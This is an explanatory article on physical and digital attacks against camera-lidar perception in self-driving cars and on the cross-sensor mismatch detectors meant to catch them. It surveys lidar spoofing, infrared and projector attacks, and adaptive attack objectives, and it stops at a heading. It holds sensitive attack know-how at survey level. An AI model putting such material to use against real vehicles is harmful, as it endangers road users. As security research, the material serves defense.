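# Physical limits on attacks that evade camera–lidar mismatch detectors

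## How cameras and lidar see the road, and how their disagreement is detected

A self-driving car uses perception software to find the vehicles, people and objects around it. This software turns sensor data into a list of objects and their positions many times a second, and the planning software uses that list to steer and brake. Many robotaxis use both cameras, which record images, and lidar, which measures distances by firing laser pulses and timing their echoes. Because the two sensors cover the same street by different physical means, an onboard computer can compare their data. A *cross-sensor detector* makes this comparison and raises an alarm when camera and lidar disagree about the scene.

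An attacker can try to make a car hit an obstacle, or brake hard for no reason, by corrupting its perception. The best-known ways of corrupting a camera don't affect the lidar. If the lidar data stay accurate, the corruption should show up as a mismatch between the two sensors.

The check needs both cameras and lidar, so driverless cars that have only cameras can't run it. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes its sixth-generation system as a combination of cameras, imaging radar and lidar, with short-range lidars that let the software attach accurate distances to camera imagery. An earlier announcement by Waymo (2024) listed 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars. About 300 of the new vehicles, called the Ojai, were in commercial service by August 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's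 Zoox also carries lidar and radar, while Tesla relies on cameras only.

### What each sensor records

Each pixel of a camera image records the color and brightness of the light arriving from one direction, but not how far that light has travelled. A car 40 meters away therefore fills the same pixels as a half-size picture of it at 20 meters. Software can infer depth from perspective, familiar sizes or the difference between two cameras' views, but a misleading image can make the estimate wrong.

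Lidar measures the missing quantity directly. As *PhantomLiDAR* sets out (*PhantomLiDAR* (2024) is a study of signal injection against these sensors), the device registers the direction and firing time t₀ of each pulse, then finds the arrival time t₁ and strength of the echo. The range is

R = c(t₁ − t₀)/2,

where c is the speed of light and the division by two accounts for the trip out and back. An object 30 meters away returns its echo after about 200 nanoseconds, and an error of 10 nanoseconds shifts the point by a meter and a half. By sweeping its beams across the scene, the sensor builds up a point cloud, a set of 3D positions. Each point comes with an intensity, the strength of the reflected laser light, which *Lidar for Autonomous Driving* (2020) lists as the other half of the output.

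A lidar can record millions of points a second and still place only a few on a narrow, distant object. If neighboring beams are 0.2 degrees apart, their points are about 17 centimeters apart at 50 meters, so a narrow object at that distance gets two or three points per sweep line. Lidar also records almost no color. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes using lidar for 3D geometry and cameras for reading street signs and the colors of traffic lights.

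That division limits any cross-sensor detector, because two sensors can contradict each other only about things they both measure, mostly the position and shape of surfaces. A sticker that makes a network misread a speed limit sign does not change the sign's shape or position, so the lidar data contain little that could reveal it.

### Putting a lidar point onto a pixel

To compare the two records, the computer must know which pixel a given lidar point should land on. Calibration supplies the numbers. Extrinsic calibration gives the rotation and translation between the two sensors, and intrinsic calibration gives the camera's own properties, such as its focal length and the position of its image center. Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues (2025), in *Cal or No Cal?*, write out the whole chain for KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives:

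y = P · R · T · x.

Here x is the point in the lidar's coordinates. The matrix T converts it to the camera's coordinates, R aligns it with the corrected image plane, and P applies the focal length and center offsets. Dividing by the point's depth Z then gives the pixel. For a simple camera with focal length f in pixels, a point X meters to the right appears f·X/Z pixels to the right of the image center.

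With f = 1000, a point 2 meters to the right and 20 meters ahead lands 100 pixels right of center, and so does a point 4 meters to the right and 40 meters ahead. A point's pixel position therefore does not determine its range, only the ray it lies on. Similarly, a box in the image determines only a pyramid of space, the *frustum*, which contains every position that an object in the box could have. A false lidar point can sit at many depths inside the frustum and still be consistent with the box.

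Calibration errors cause false disagreement, which can be estimated with the same arithmetic. In this example camera, a rotation error of half a degree moves points near the image center by about 9 pixels at any range. A sideways error of 10 centimeters moves a point by 20 pixels at 5 meters and 2 pixels at 50 meters. Tahiraj and colleagues attribute calibration drift to temperature changes and vibration on the road, and they train a network to recognize it from the image and the projected points.

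Drift is one source of *benign mismatch*, meaning disagreement with no attacker behind it. Glare, darkness and reflections also cause it, as does occlusion, because sensors at different places on the car have different blind spots. Waymo mentions raindrops, grime and ice on camera lenses, and says it re-engineered its lidar partly to avoid distorted point clouds near highly reflective signs. Every detector has to tolerate some benign mismatch, so an attacker can try to keep the mismatch from an attack within that tolerance.

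Sensors can also agree while one of them is wrong. In *Agreement Is Not Accuracy*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) built six identical camera–lidar rigs, machined to about a tenth of a millimeter, so that they knew where each lidar sat relative to its camera. Ordinary calibration misplaced the lidar by an average of 7.57 millimeters, largely because a small error in the lidar's internal beam angles had distorted the estimate of its position. Correcting the angles cut the discrepancy to 3.04 millimeters, yet the usual measures of consistency on the calibration target hardly changed. An error of a few millimeters won't hide a pedestrian, but the experiment shows that a match between two sensors' records doesn't establish that either is correct.

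### Fusing the two sensors

Perception software combines, or fuses, the sensors whether or not anyone is watching for attacks. There are two common designs.

In rule-based fusion, separate camera and lidar networks detect objects before their results are combined. The camera network outputs boxes in the image, each with a label and a confidence score, and the lidar network outputs boxes in 3D. According to *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of attacks on perception, the program then projects each 3D box into the image and pairs it with a camera box if their overlap exceeds a threshold. Overlap is usually measured as intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Hand-written rules then decide which sensor takes priority. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the open-source driving systems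 Baidu Apollo and Autoware work this way, and that the design is easier to debug than a network.

The alternative is to merge the data inside a neural network before any objects are detected. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021) attacks a detector in which one branch extracts features from the image and another from the lidar point cloud. The network then projects the image features into 3D and joins them to the lidar features. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company uses a network of this general type, a "Sensor Fusion Encoder" that combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects.

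Fusion compares sensors, as attack detection does, but it has to produce an answer in every frame, even when the inputs conflict, and it doesn't have to flag the conflict. If the fusion follows rules, an engineer can look up which boxes had no match. A fusion network resolves the conflict within its weights, where it is harder to trace. Waymo's posts describe fusion and a separate safety layer that checks the car's planned path against physical limits and traffic law. They don't mention an alarm for camera–lidar disagreement.

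### Checks for disagreement

Cross-sensor detectors differ in how early in processing they compare the sensors. An *output-level check* compares finished detections, such as boxes and labels. It takes little computation, but it has nothing to compare if both networks miss the same object. A *signal-level check* compares raw or lightly processed data, such as lidar range and depth estimated from the image. It can detect a solid object in the road that no network has labelled, but it is affected by all the noise in the depth estimate.

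A *cross-task detector* compares two outputs computed from the same camera image, rather than comparing camera with lidar. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare object detection, which draws boxes, with instance segmentation, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. A box and an outline match if they overlap enough and carry the same label. The score for an image is the harmonic mean of the share of boxes with a match and the share of outlines with a match. With 10 boxes, 8 outlines and 6 matches, the shares are 0.6 and 0.75 and the score is 0.67. A score below a chosen threshold triggers the alarm.

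Choosing the threshold means trading one kind of error for another. The *false positive rate* is the share of attack-free inputs that set off the alarm, and the *false negative rate* is the share of attacked inputs that don't. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues note that a threshold of 0.75 would flag clean images and a threshold of 0.2 would let attacked ones through. They tested 30 pairs of networks on 1,000 driving images and summarized each pair by the probability that a random clean image scores higher than a random attacked one. That probability exceeded 85% for every pair and reached 99.9% for the best.

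How much that matters depends on the attacker. The attacker in this test was *white-box*, meaning that it had full access to the architecture and weights of the network under attack. But each perturbation targeted only one network, with no term for keeping the consistency score high. An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the defense it must pass, and white-box access to a perception model doesn't make an attack adaptive. One perturbation cut the accuracy score of the detection network it targeted from 30.2 to 0.18, and it also cut the score of a segmentation network with the same backbone (the shared type of feature extractor) from 19.8 to 1.5. The alarm could still work because the two networks failed in different ways, so an adaptive attacker would naturally try to make them fail in the same way.

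The more important difference here is that both tasks in a cross-task comparison read the same pixels, so a painted patch reaches both at once. To forge agreement between camera and lidar, an attacker has to alter the readings of both sensors. Success rates against one type of detector therefore shouldn't be applied to the other.

### From edited data to a real road

Most attacks on perception are hiding attacks or phantom attacks. A *hiding attack* makes the vehicle miss a real object, which can lead to a collision. A *phantom attack* makes it report an object that isn't there, which can lead to sudden braking or a swerve. If paint hides a parked car from the camera network, the lidar still records a car-shaped cluster of points in the same place. When a projector casts a pedestrian's image onto the road, the lidar points at those pixels still lie on flat asphalt. A detector can catch either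 attack if it checks for the mismatch between the sensors and can distinguish it from benign mismatches.

An attacker who can edit the sensor data does not face this difficulty. A *joint digital attack* edits the data directly and optimizes the changes to fool the perception model and the detector together. Even without that optimization, the attacker can make the two streams match, because exact alignment in a data file takes only one application of the projection equation. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) inserted false objects into 400 KITTI scenes, each one an image patch with a cluster of lidar points aligned to it in 3D, and deceived a fusion model in 85.5% of attempts. The study simulated what an infrared projector and a lidar spoofer might achieve together but built neither device.

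To attack a vehicle on the road, an attacker needs an *attack channel*, a physical means of changing what a sensor records, such as paint, projected light, laser pulses, mirrors or a shaped object. Cao and colleagues note that stickers and paint change an object's texture but not its shape, so they barely affect the point cloud. When they wrote, laser spoofing had worked against lidar perception, but no one had shown that it could also fool camera models. An attacker could in principle use a separate channel for each sensor, but would have to synchronize them precisely. A *one-sensor attacker* has a channel that alters the data of only one sensor.

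The question is whether the detector still works against attackers limited to physical means, such as paint and light, even if attackers who can edit the sensor data directly can optimize away the disagreement between camera and lidar.

For years the field assumed that not all sensors can be attacked at the same time. Cao and colleagues reason that if at least one source remains untouched, some possible fusion algorithm could always rely on it to detect or prevent the attack. But the algorithm would have to know which source to rely on. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that disagreement indicates abnormal sensing but does not always reveal which sensor is responsible. A detector, unlike a fusion algorithm, needs only to find the mismatch, but the car must then decide how to respond to an alarm that does not identify the sensor at fault.

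Cao and colleagues showed that the assumption does not always hold, using a 3D-printed traffic cone whose altered shape affects both sensors at once. Their result leaves open how ordinary one-sensor attacks fare against a car with both sensors, which researchers have rarely tested. *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles by Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), counted 59 attacks on object detection or localization and found that researchers had evaluated only 4 of them under sensor fusion.

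## Establishing what the detector compares and which digital attacks it survives

Before weighing any test result, an evaluator should write down the data the detector takes in, the score it computes from them, and the threshold at which it raises the alarm. A cross-sensor detector computes a disagreement score s(x_c, x_l) from camera data x_c and lidar data x_l, and raises the alarm when s exceeds a threshold τ. Some detectors score agreement instead and raise the alarm when the score falls too low.

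The list of inputs should name the physical device behind each one, because that determines how much an attacker has to control. For example, painting a wall changes both images from a pair of cameras, and it can also change a depth map computed from those images, even though the depth map looks like a separate input on a diagram.

The choice of score determines which attacks the detector can catch. Suppose a car is parked 30 meters ahead, and an attacker alters the camera image so that the camera network no longer reports it. An output-level check raises an alarm because the lidar box has no matching camera box. A signal-level check compares depths, so it misses the attack if the altered image still yields about 30 meters at those pixels. The threshold determines how much mismatch goes undetected. If a depth check tolerates errors of 3 meters, an attacker can make the parked car appear 33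 meters away without triggering an alarm.

### Inside a learned detector

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, built a detector into the fusion network. The network takes k inputs, x₁ to xₖ, and a separate feature extractor gᵢ turns each one into features zᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ), numbers that summarize what the input contains. A fusion stage combines the features and predicts the objects. Yang and colleagues trained an ordinary network of this kind on clean data, froze its feature extractors, and added two parts to the fusion stage.

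One is the *odd-one-out network*, o. It takes all k sets of features and returns k + 1 probabilities. Output i is the probability that input i has been tampered with and its features are therefore inconsistent with the others. The last output is the probability that every input is clean.

To train this network, Yang and colleagues generated an attacked version of each input in turn. Write zᵢ* for the features of the attacked input i, and z₋ᵢ for the clean features of all the others. Training minimizes the average, over many scenes, of

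−[log o(z)ₖ₊₁ + Σᵢ log o(zᵢ*, z₋ᵢ)ᵢ], with i running from 1 to k.

Each term is a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. The penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. With three inputs, each scene provides four training examples, one with clean data and three with a single attacked input. The network never trains on a scene with two attacked inputs.

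The other addition is a set of k + 1 small fusion networks, e₁ to eₖ₊₁. Network eᵢ leaves out input i, while eₖ₊₁ uses everything. The odd-one-out probabilities determine how much each of them contributes to the result:

z_output = Σᵢ o(z)ᵢ · eᵢ(z), with i running from 1 to k + 1.

If the odd-one-out network assigns a probability of 0.95 to tampering with the color image, 95% of the weight goes to the fusion network that ignores the color image. The design reweights the inputs continuously instead of raising an alarm, so it needs no threshold. An engineer who also wanted an alarm could set a threshold on 1 − o(z)ₖ₊₁, the total probability of tampering.

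Yang and colleagues tested the design on KITTI with three inputs: the color image, the lidar points projected into the image as a depth map, and a second depth map estimated from stereo cameras. They attacked one input at a time with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the data in small steps that each raise the network's error. They used 10 steps and limited the total change in each value to a sixteenth of its range. The attack was white-box and adaptive, since it used full knowledge of the defended network, including the odd-one-out part.

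The table gives average precision for cars at KITTI's medium difficulty. Average precision is a score out of 100 that rises as a detector finds more real objects and falls as it reports more false ones. The fourth column gives the score of a network that Yang and colleagues trained without the attacked input, as an estimate of the best achievable result. The last column shows how often the odd-one-out network was right. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

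| Attacked input | Plain fusion | With the defense | Attacked input left out | Right answer from the odd-one-out network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 90.6 | – | 96.2% |
| Color image | 14.3 | 85.1 | 90.4 | 93.5% |
| Lidar depth | 1.6 | 87.8 | 93.2 | 98.2% |
| Stereo depth | 3.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 | 98.0% |

Plain fusion's performance collapsed whichever input was attacked, even though the other two were clean. Extra sensors therefore give little protection unless the fusion network has learned to discount a compromised one. The defense recovered most of the loss but lowered performance on clean data by about 3 points. It did almost as well for smaller objects. When the color image was attacked, average precision for pedestrians was 73.9 with the defense and 10.7 with plain fusion.

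Most of this gain seems to come from identifying the attacked input. When Yang and colleagues replaced the odd-one-out network with one that guessed at random, average precision for cars under the color-image attack dropped to 17.9. A version that compared finished boxes and confidence scores instead of features identified an attacked color image 86.8% of the time, down from 93.5%, and average precision fell from 85.1 to 77.6. This is some evidence against relying on output-level checks alone, because the features appear to carry information about tampering that is lost in the boxes.

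These numbers are limited evidence about a car on the road, for several reasons. The attacks were digital and altered only one of the three inputs. Yang and colleagues left physical attacks and attacks on several inputs to future work. The two clean inputs can form a majority against the altered one, but a car that compares a single color image with a single lidar record has no majority to show which sensor is at fault.

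Counting three inputs also overstates their independence, because two of them come from cameras. In the experiment, an attack on the color image did not change the stereo depth map. Real paint would appear in the color image and in both stereo images. If it misled both camera-based inputs in compatible ways, the lidar might appear to be the faulty input, and the fusion stage would then discard the only accurate one. Yang and colleagues did not test this case.

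The attack's loss rewarded errors in the predicted boxes but did not separately reward a high "all clean" probability. The attack still put indirect pressure on the odd-one-out network, because that network steers the fusion and fooling it often helps produce wrong boxes. But an attacker facing an alarm would try directly to avoid triggering it, and might accept less damage to stay undetected. The identification rates of 93.5% to 98.2% don't measure how well the network would do against that attacker.

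The approach also works better when the inputs have more in common. Yang and colleagues ran it on kitchen videos, where the inputs were images, motion and sound, and the network was right on only 73.4% of attacks on the images and 66.8% of clean cases. They attribute the low accuracy to the smaller overlap in what those inputs record. The three KITTI inputs overlap much more, which helps explain the better results there.

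### A check assembled from separate rules

An engineer can also write the comparison by hand. Liu and Park (2021), in *Seeing is Not Always Believing*, did this with a detector called LIFE, and used learned components for part of it. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, describe LIFE as a design for cars that carry stereo cameras with an all-round view and a central lidar. It makes three comparisons:

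- Object matching compares the objects detected in the camera data with those detected in the lidar data, as both appear from the front. This is an output-level check.
- The corresponding-point method computes 3D positions for a small set of distinctive points in the stereo images, then looks for a lidar point at each position. This is a signal-level check.
- Sensor reliability evaluation uses learned models to predict what a sensor should record, and compares the prediction with what it did record.

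Splitting the check into separate comparisons lets an engineer look up which one failed, as with rule-based fusion. One comparison can also work when another can't, since the corresponding-point method needs no detected objects and can still work when object matching has nothing to compare.

However, the corresponding-point method checks only the places where the images have distinctive points, so it may never check a false lidar cluster in a blank region. Object matching uses the front view, which does not show range. Hallyburton and colleagues argue on these grounds that LIFE would miss their frustum attack, which places false lidar points in line with a real object, but they did not run LIFE to confirm this.

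Liu and Park tested LIFE against what Hallyburton and colleagues call naive spoofing, in which the attacker adds false lidar points without trying to match the camera's view. A detector ought to catch that, so good results against it are little evidence of how LIFE would perform against an attacker who knows the three comparisons. *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) also proposes a framework meant to detect attacks and identify which camera or lidar is under attack.

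### What control of both streams gives an attacker

An attacker who can edit both data streams can write the detector into the optimization. Let δ_c and δ_l be the changes to the camera and lidar data. A joint digital attack looks for the changes that maximize

L_task(x_c + δ_c, x_l + δ_l) − λ · s(x_c + δ_c, x_l + δ_l),

usually with a limit on the size of both changes. L_task measures how wrong the perception model's output is, s is the detector's disagreement score, and λ sets the balance between them. With λ at zero this is an ordinary attack that ignores the detector. As λ rises, the attacker gives up some damage in return for a lower score. The attacker doesn't need to bring the score to zero, only below τ, and can spend everything left over on damage.

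An attacker who can write any values into both the camera and lidar streams can always evade a usable detector. Suppose the attacker wants the car to register an empty road where a truck has stopped. A road that really was empty would have produced some pair of camera and lidar records, and a usable detector must not raise an alarm on that pair, or it would raise one on every empty road. The attacker can supply exactly that pair. The detector relies on data the attacker failed to change, and here there are none. No choice of score or threshold helps, because the forged data are identical to honest data.

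If the lidar data is fixed, the attacker can vary only δ_c, so harmful changes to the image have a minimum achievable score. The attack can get past the detector if that minimum is below τ, even though the lidar data is accurate, but no amount of optimization will get it past if the minimum is above τ.

If an attacker makes the image look like open road up to 60 meters when the parked car is at 30 meters, the camera and lidar disagree by 30 meters. That exceeds a 3-meter tolerance, and the attacker can't fix it without changing the lidar data. An attacker who only needs the car to appear at 33 meters stays within the tolerance, and one who changes the camera network's label but not the estimated depth doesn't change a depth-based score. Limiting the attacker to one sensor therefore helps the defender only when the harmful change affects something the detector compares.

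The argument about forged data shows that an attacker with unlimited control of both streams can always succeed, but not that an attacker limited to small changes will succeed easily. If each pixel can change by only a few percent, the attacker may be unable to produce the image of an empty road, and then has to find some stranger combination of inputs that fools the perception model and keeps the mismatch score low. Experiments are needed to determine how common such combinations are.

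Experiments in which a joint digital attack defeats a camera–lidar mismatch detector are hard to find. The closest ones attack perception models that have no such detector. *Probing Vulnerabilities of Vision-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems* reports almost complete success for white-box attacks that perturb every type of input a model uses, including both images and lidar for models that take both. It covers several networks that combine sensor data into a bird's-eye view of the scene, such as BEVDet and BEVFormer. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, lists a 2025 digital attack that misaligns the sensors' data in time. The listed target is again a fusion network that detects 3D objects. These results show that such networks fail when both streams are corrupted, but not how often the corrupted streams would have passed a consistency check.

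The claim that joint attacks easily defeat cross-sensor detectors therefore rests partly on evidence from other kinds of detector, including those used in image classification. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports that an attack called Orthogonal PGD fooled most of the leading detectors in that field. A classifier assigns one label to a whole image, and a detector attached to it has no second sensor to compare against. It is reasonable to expect similar weaknesses in a learned camera–lidar detector, but the success rates can't be assumed to carry over.

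By contrast, two networks that read the same sensor proved hard to fool together in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), at least for an attacker who could only add a cluster of points. The paper presents SVF, a lidar-only defense. A segmentation network gives each lidar point a confidence score for how likely it is to belong to a vehicle, then passes the scores to the object detection network. Points on real vehicles had an average score of about 0.73, while injected clusters built without SVF in mind stayed below 0.08. An adaptive attack optimized the cluster to fool both networks, but its score never reached 0.2.

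SVF was not secure. When Hallyburton and colleagues later tried their frustum attack on an SVF-protected network, 90.3% of the attacks they sampled succeeded. The designers' adaptive attack had failed because of where and how it placed its points, and the frustum attack succeeded with a different strategy that required no knowledge of the network. When a defense survives its designers' own adaptive attack, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard they tried and how many strategies they considered.

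### Checks that read one image twice

Cross-task detectors have had more adaptive testing than cross-sensor ones. Klingner and colleagues use a single network that estimates depth and assigns each pixel to a class such as road or car. Their detector extracts edges from the image, the depth map and the class map. In a clean scene, the outline of a car tends to appear as an edge in all three. The detector scores how well each pair of edge maps agrees, using a standard measure of image similarity, and raises the alarm if at least two of the three scores fall below their individual thresholds. Klingner and colleagues set the thresholds on clean images to give a false positive rate of 5%.

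Detection depended heavily on the strength of the perturbation, which Klingner and colleagues define as the root-mean-square change in pixel values, apparently on a scale of 0 to 255. For a PGD attack on the class map in KITTI images, the detector caught 96% of attacks at strength 16, 71% at strength 8 and 31% at strength 4. At strengths 1 and 2 it caught 5% to 6%, which is about its false alarm rate on clean images. The detector did better on Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes, where it caught 85% at strength 4. Klingner and colleagues acknowledge that PGD perturbations of strength 4 or less can badly damage the network's output and still escape detection.

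Their adaptive attack has the same form as the joint objective above. It maximizes

J_depth + J_seg − μ · J_con,

where J_depth and J_seg are the errors in depth and segmentation, J_con measures the inconsistency between edges, and μ is the weight on evading the detector. The extra term made almost no difference. At strength 8 on KITTI, the detector caught 74% of attacks without the term, 76% with μ = 0.01 and 77% with μ = 1. Klingner and colleagues suggest that the two goals conflict: ruining the outputs moves their edges away from the edges in the image, and restoring the edges tends to repair the outputs.

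That explanation is plausible for an attack that tries to ruin the whole scene, but less convincing for one that tries to erase a single pedestrian. Erasing one figure alters few edges, so a score computed over the full image would hardly change. Klingner and colleagues concede that the detector may do worse on local perturbations and propose running it on image patches instead. The attack could also have been stronger, since it used only two values of μ and its consistency term was a smooth substitute for the real score, which involves a step that gradients can't pass through. Random Gaussian noise of strength 8 also set off the alarm on 96% of KITTI images, so a noisy camera could trigger the detector without an attack.

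Chen and colleagues' detector compares object boxes with object outlines. They tested a sequence of increasingly successful attacks. The *joint attack* maximizes the errors of both networks but ignores the detector. The *adaptive attack* adds a term that makes the two networks' candidate objects more similar, before either network discards its duplicates. The table gives both networks' average precision, averaged over object classes, and the consistency score, which is 1 for perfect agreement.

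| Attack | Detection network | Segmentation network | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On the detection network only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On the segmentation network only | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| On both, ignoring the detector | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| On both, with the consistency term | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

Compared with the joint attack, the adaptive attack raised the score from 0.34 to 0.52 and still left both networks nearly useless. The detector held up fairly well. Even when the attack put almost all its weight on consistency, a random clean image outscored a random attacked one 95% of the time. That figure averages over all thresholds, though, and a threshold that keeps false alarms rare could miss considerably more than 5% of attacks. Chen and colleagues note that the attack's loss function could be improved, and a better attack might close more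 of the gap between 0.52 and 0.91.

As in Klingner and colleagues' work, the test attacks did far more damage than a real attacker would need. The consistency score counts matches over the whole image, so a single missing object has little effect on a busy street. In a scene with 20 objects where both networks agree perfectly, a patch might hide one pedestrian from the detection network only. All 19 remaining boxes would have a matching outline, and 19 of the 20 outlines would have a matching box. These shares, 1 and 0.95, give a score of 0.97. That is higher than the average for clean images, so no workable threshold would catch the attack, even if it were not adaptive. An engineer could fix this weakness by scoring each object separately, but then any ordinary disagreement between the networks could set off the alarm.

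Chen and colleagues also tested their detector on a real road. They printed a stop sign with a pattern designed to fool the detection network and drove toward it from 50 meters away in a test vehicle with a front camera. At 25 and 20 meters, the detection network missed the sign but the segmentation network still found it, and the detector logged an alert in real time. The alert did not reach the driving software. This is useful evidence that printing and viewing distance don't remove the inconsistency between the networks. But the pattern targeted only the detection network, so it resembles the digital attack on that network alone, whose low score of 0.10 makes it easier to detect than the attacks on both networks. Testing an adaptive physical attacker would require a printed pattern designed against both networks and the consistency score.

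Using paint or projected light does not prevent that attack. A cross-task detector's score has the form s(a(x), b(x)), where a and b are the two tasks and x is the image they share, so the attacker can optimize the full joint objective with one printed pattern. Being limited to one sensor does not constrain the attacker, because this detector has only one.

Physical attackers face other difficulties because a patch covers only part of the image, printers can't reproduce every color, and the pattern has to work from different distances and in different light. These difficulties make it harder to fool a single task as well as two together, and unlike a lidar, they don't provide a fixed record to check the image against.

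The low success of adaptive attacks on cross-task detectors is therefore only indirect evidence about camera–lidar checks. It suggests that forcing two networks into the same mistake takes real effort even when the attacker controls all their input, which is a reason for caution about calling joint digital attacks easy. Cross-task detectors are protected by the difficulty of the optimization, which a better algorithm could overcome, whereas no algorithm lets a camera-only attack change the lidar data. Cross-task detectors also have a blind spot that camera–lidar checks don't share. Laser pulses that create a phantom car in the point cloud don't change the camera image, so the two tasks still agree and the detector raises no alarm.

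## Listing what each physical channel can change in each sensor

Whether an attack changes only one sensor's data depends on what each sensor responds to. A camera adds up all the light that reaches each pixel during an exposure, while a lidar registers only brief pulses near its own wavelength. For each physical channel, an evaluator can note what it does to both sensors, how far away it has worked, and whether anyone has tested it on a moving car.

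### Paint, projectors and infrared lamps

Paint and printed patterns don't move a surface, so the lidar points stay in the right place. Chen and colleagues printed a stop sign that their detection network missed from 25 meters away, but a lidar would still have recorded it as a flat plate on a pole.

A projector adds its light to the ambient light, so it works best in the dark. *Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports success rates of up to 100% for images projected onto three-dimensional objects in low ambient light. Daylight severely limits this channel, because a projector that spreads 3,000 lumens over 2 square meters adds only 1,500 lux, whereas direct sunlight supplies around 100,000.

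Light that flickers too fast for people to notice can leave stripes across a traffic sign in a camera image, because many cameras expose an image row by row. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) tested this on a laboratory bench, where 2 meters represented 20 meters of road. The effect weakened as the ambient light grew, and it worked over a long distance only with exposures shorter than 1/500 of a second.

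Infrared light is also invisible to people, but the chips in most cameras detect it at wavelengths from about 780 to 1,000 nanometers. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) mounted a spinning infrared display on traffic signs and report high success rates against 12 classification models at distances of up to 20 meters. The camera records the whole pattern only if its exposure lasts at least one rotation, which restricts the attack to dawn and night. The flicker attack needs short exposures, so neither attack works in all light.

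In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) projected infrared patterns onto signs and reached attack success rates of up to 100%, in tests that included a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. A filter that blocks infrared light stops the attack, but they report that many carmakers leave it out because it costs money and makes the camera perform worse in low light.

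None of these light sources imitates a lidar echo, but the flicker and infrared experiments all attacked traffic signs, whose meaning can't be checked with lidar. Zimmer and colleagues assume the target car uses only cameras. Although these results are good evidence that light can mislead a camera from 20 meters away, they are weak evidence of how a cross-sensor detector would respond.

### Adding false lidar points

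To create a false lidar point, an attacker sends the sensor a laser pulse that arrives when a real echo could. The timing sets the point's distance but not its direction, because the sensor takes the direction from the beam it fired. (That still lets an attacker place points inside the frustum behind a real object.)

*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) traces how quickly the number of false points that spoofing could inject grew. Most of the work used the Velodyne VLP-16, a spinning lidar from 2016. The first attack with precise timing, in 2017, injected about 10 points. The attack in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) used about 60, and a year later *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* reached a stable maximum of 200. With better optics and electronics, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues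 injected more than 6,000 points across more than 80 degrees, from up to 10 meters away.

A car just ahead normally produces about 2,000 points across 15 degrees. An attacker who could inject only 60 or 200 points therefore had to find a weakness in the detection network that made it accept a sparse cluster as a car, but one who can inject 6,000 can reproduce the whole visible surface. Individual injected points were still off by about 10 centimeters (a timing error of 0.7 nanoseconds), and the whole pattern jumped by about 35 centimeters (2.3 nanoseconds) between frames.

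Of the seven lidars in this comparison, only the VLP-16 let the attacker choose the pattern. Four features of the other models got in the way:

- **Simultaneous firing.** The Velodyne VLP-32c fires two beams at once, so each attack pulse creates two points at the same distance.
- **Randomized timing.** Several newer lidars vary the interval between pulses, so an attacker can't predict the next one. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues calculated the resulting spread in a false point's distance. Its standard deviation ranged from 1.5 meters on one model to 110 meters on another.
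- **Pulse fingerprinting.** The Hesai XT32 sends pulses in pairs and rejects echoes with the wrong interval between them. Random attack pulses still matched often enough to create 113 points.
- **An unusual wavelength.** The Ouster OS1-32 works at 865 nanometers, and the researchers had no laser to match. They managed only 28 false points, which reflects their equipment more than the security of the design. It also suggests why a visible-light projector doesn't disturb a lidar, since even an infrared laser at the wrong wavelength had almost no effect.

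Manufacturers added randomization and fingerprinting to keep neighboring lidars from interfering with each other, but randomization also helps against false objects. In simulations based on the measurements, attacks on lidars without randomization succeeded in 80% to 100% of cases against five detection networks trained on KITTI. With randomization, the average success rate fell to between 16% and 34%. The benefit depended heavily on training data, and a network trained on nuScenes, another public dataset, still reported the false car every time. Fingerprinting at its current strength lowered the success rate by only 3% on average. The test counted any overlap with the intended position as a success, which favors the attacker.

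Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, tested the attack on a private road. They projected a false wall in front of a car driving at 60 km/h with a VLP-32c lidar on its roof. The wall averaged about 1,000 points across 10 degrees when the car was 20 to 30 meters from it, and about 400 points within 10 meters. That is fewer points than a complete false car would need, but a wall is a simple shape, and a few frames may be enough to cause hard braking. In a separate test, a car driven by the Autoware software at 15 km/h stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there while the attack continued.

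Zhang, Luo and colleagues judge that faking an object within 5 meters is still difficult against modern sensors and robust detection networks. They consider faking a moving object at medium range more practical, because the prediction software can project a collision from the object's path and make the car brake.

### Removing real lidar points

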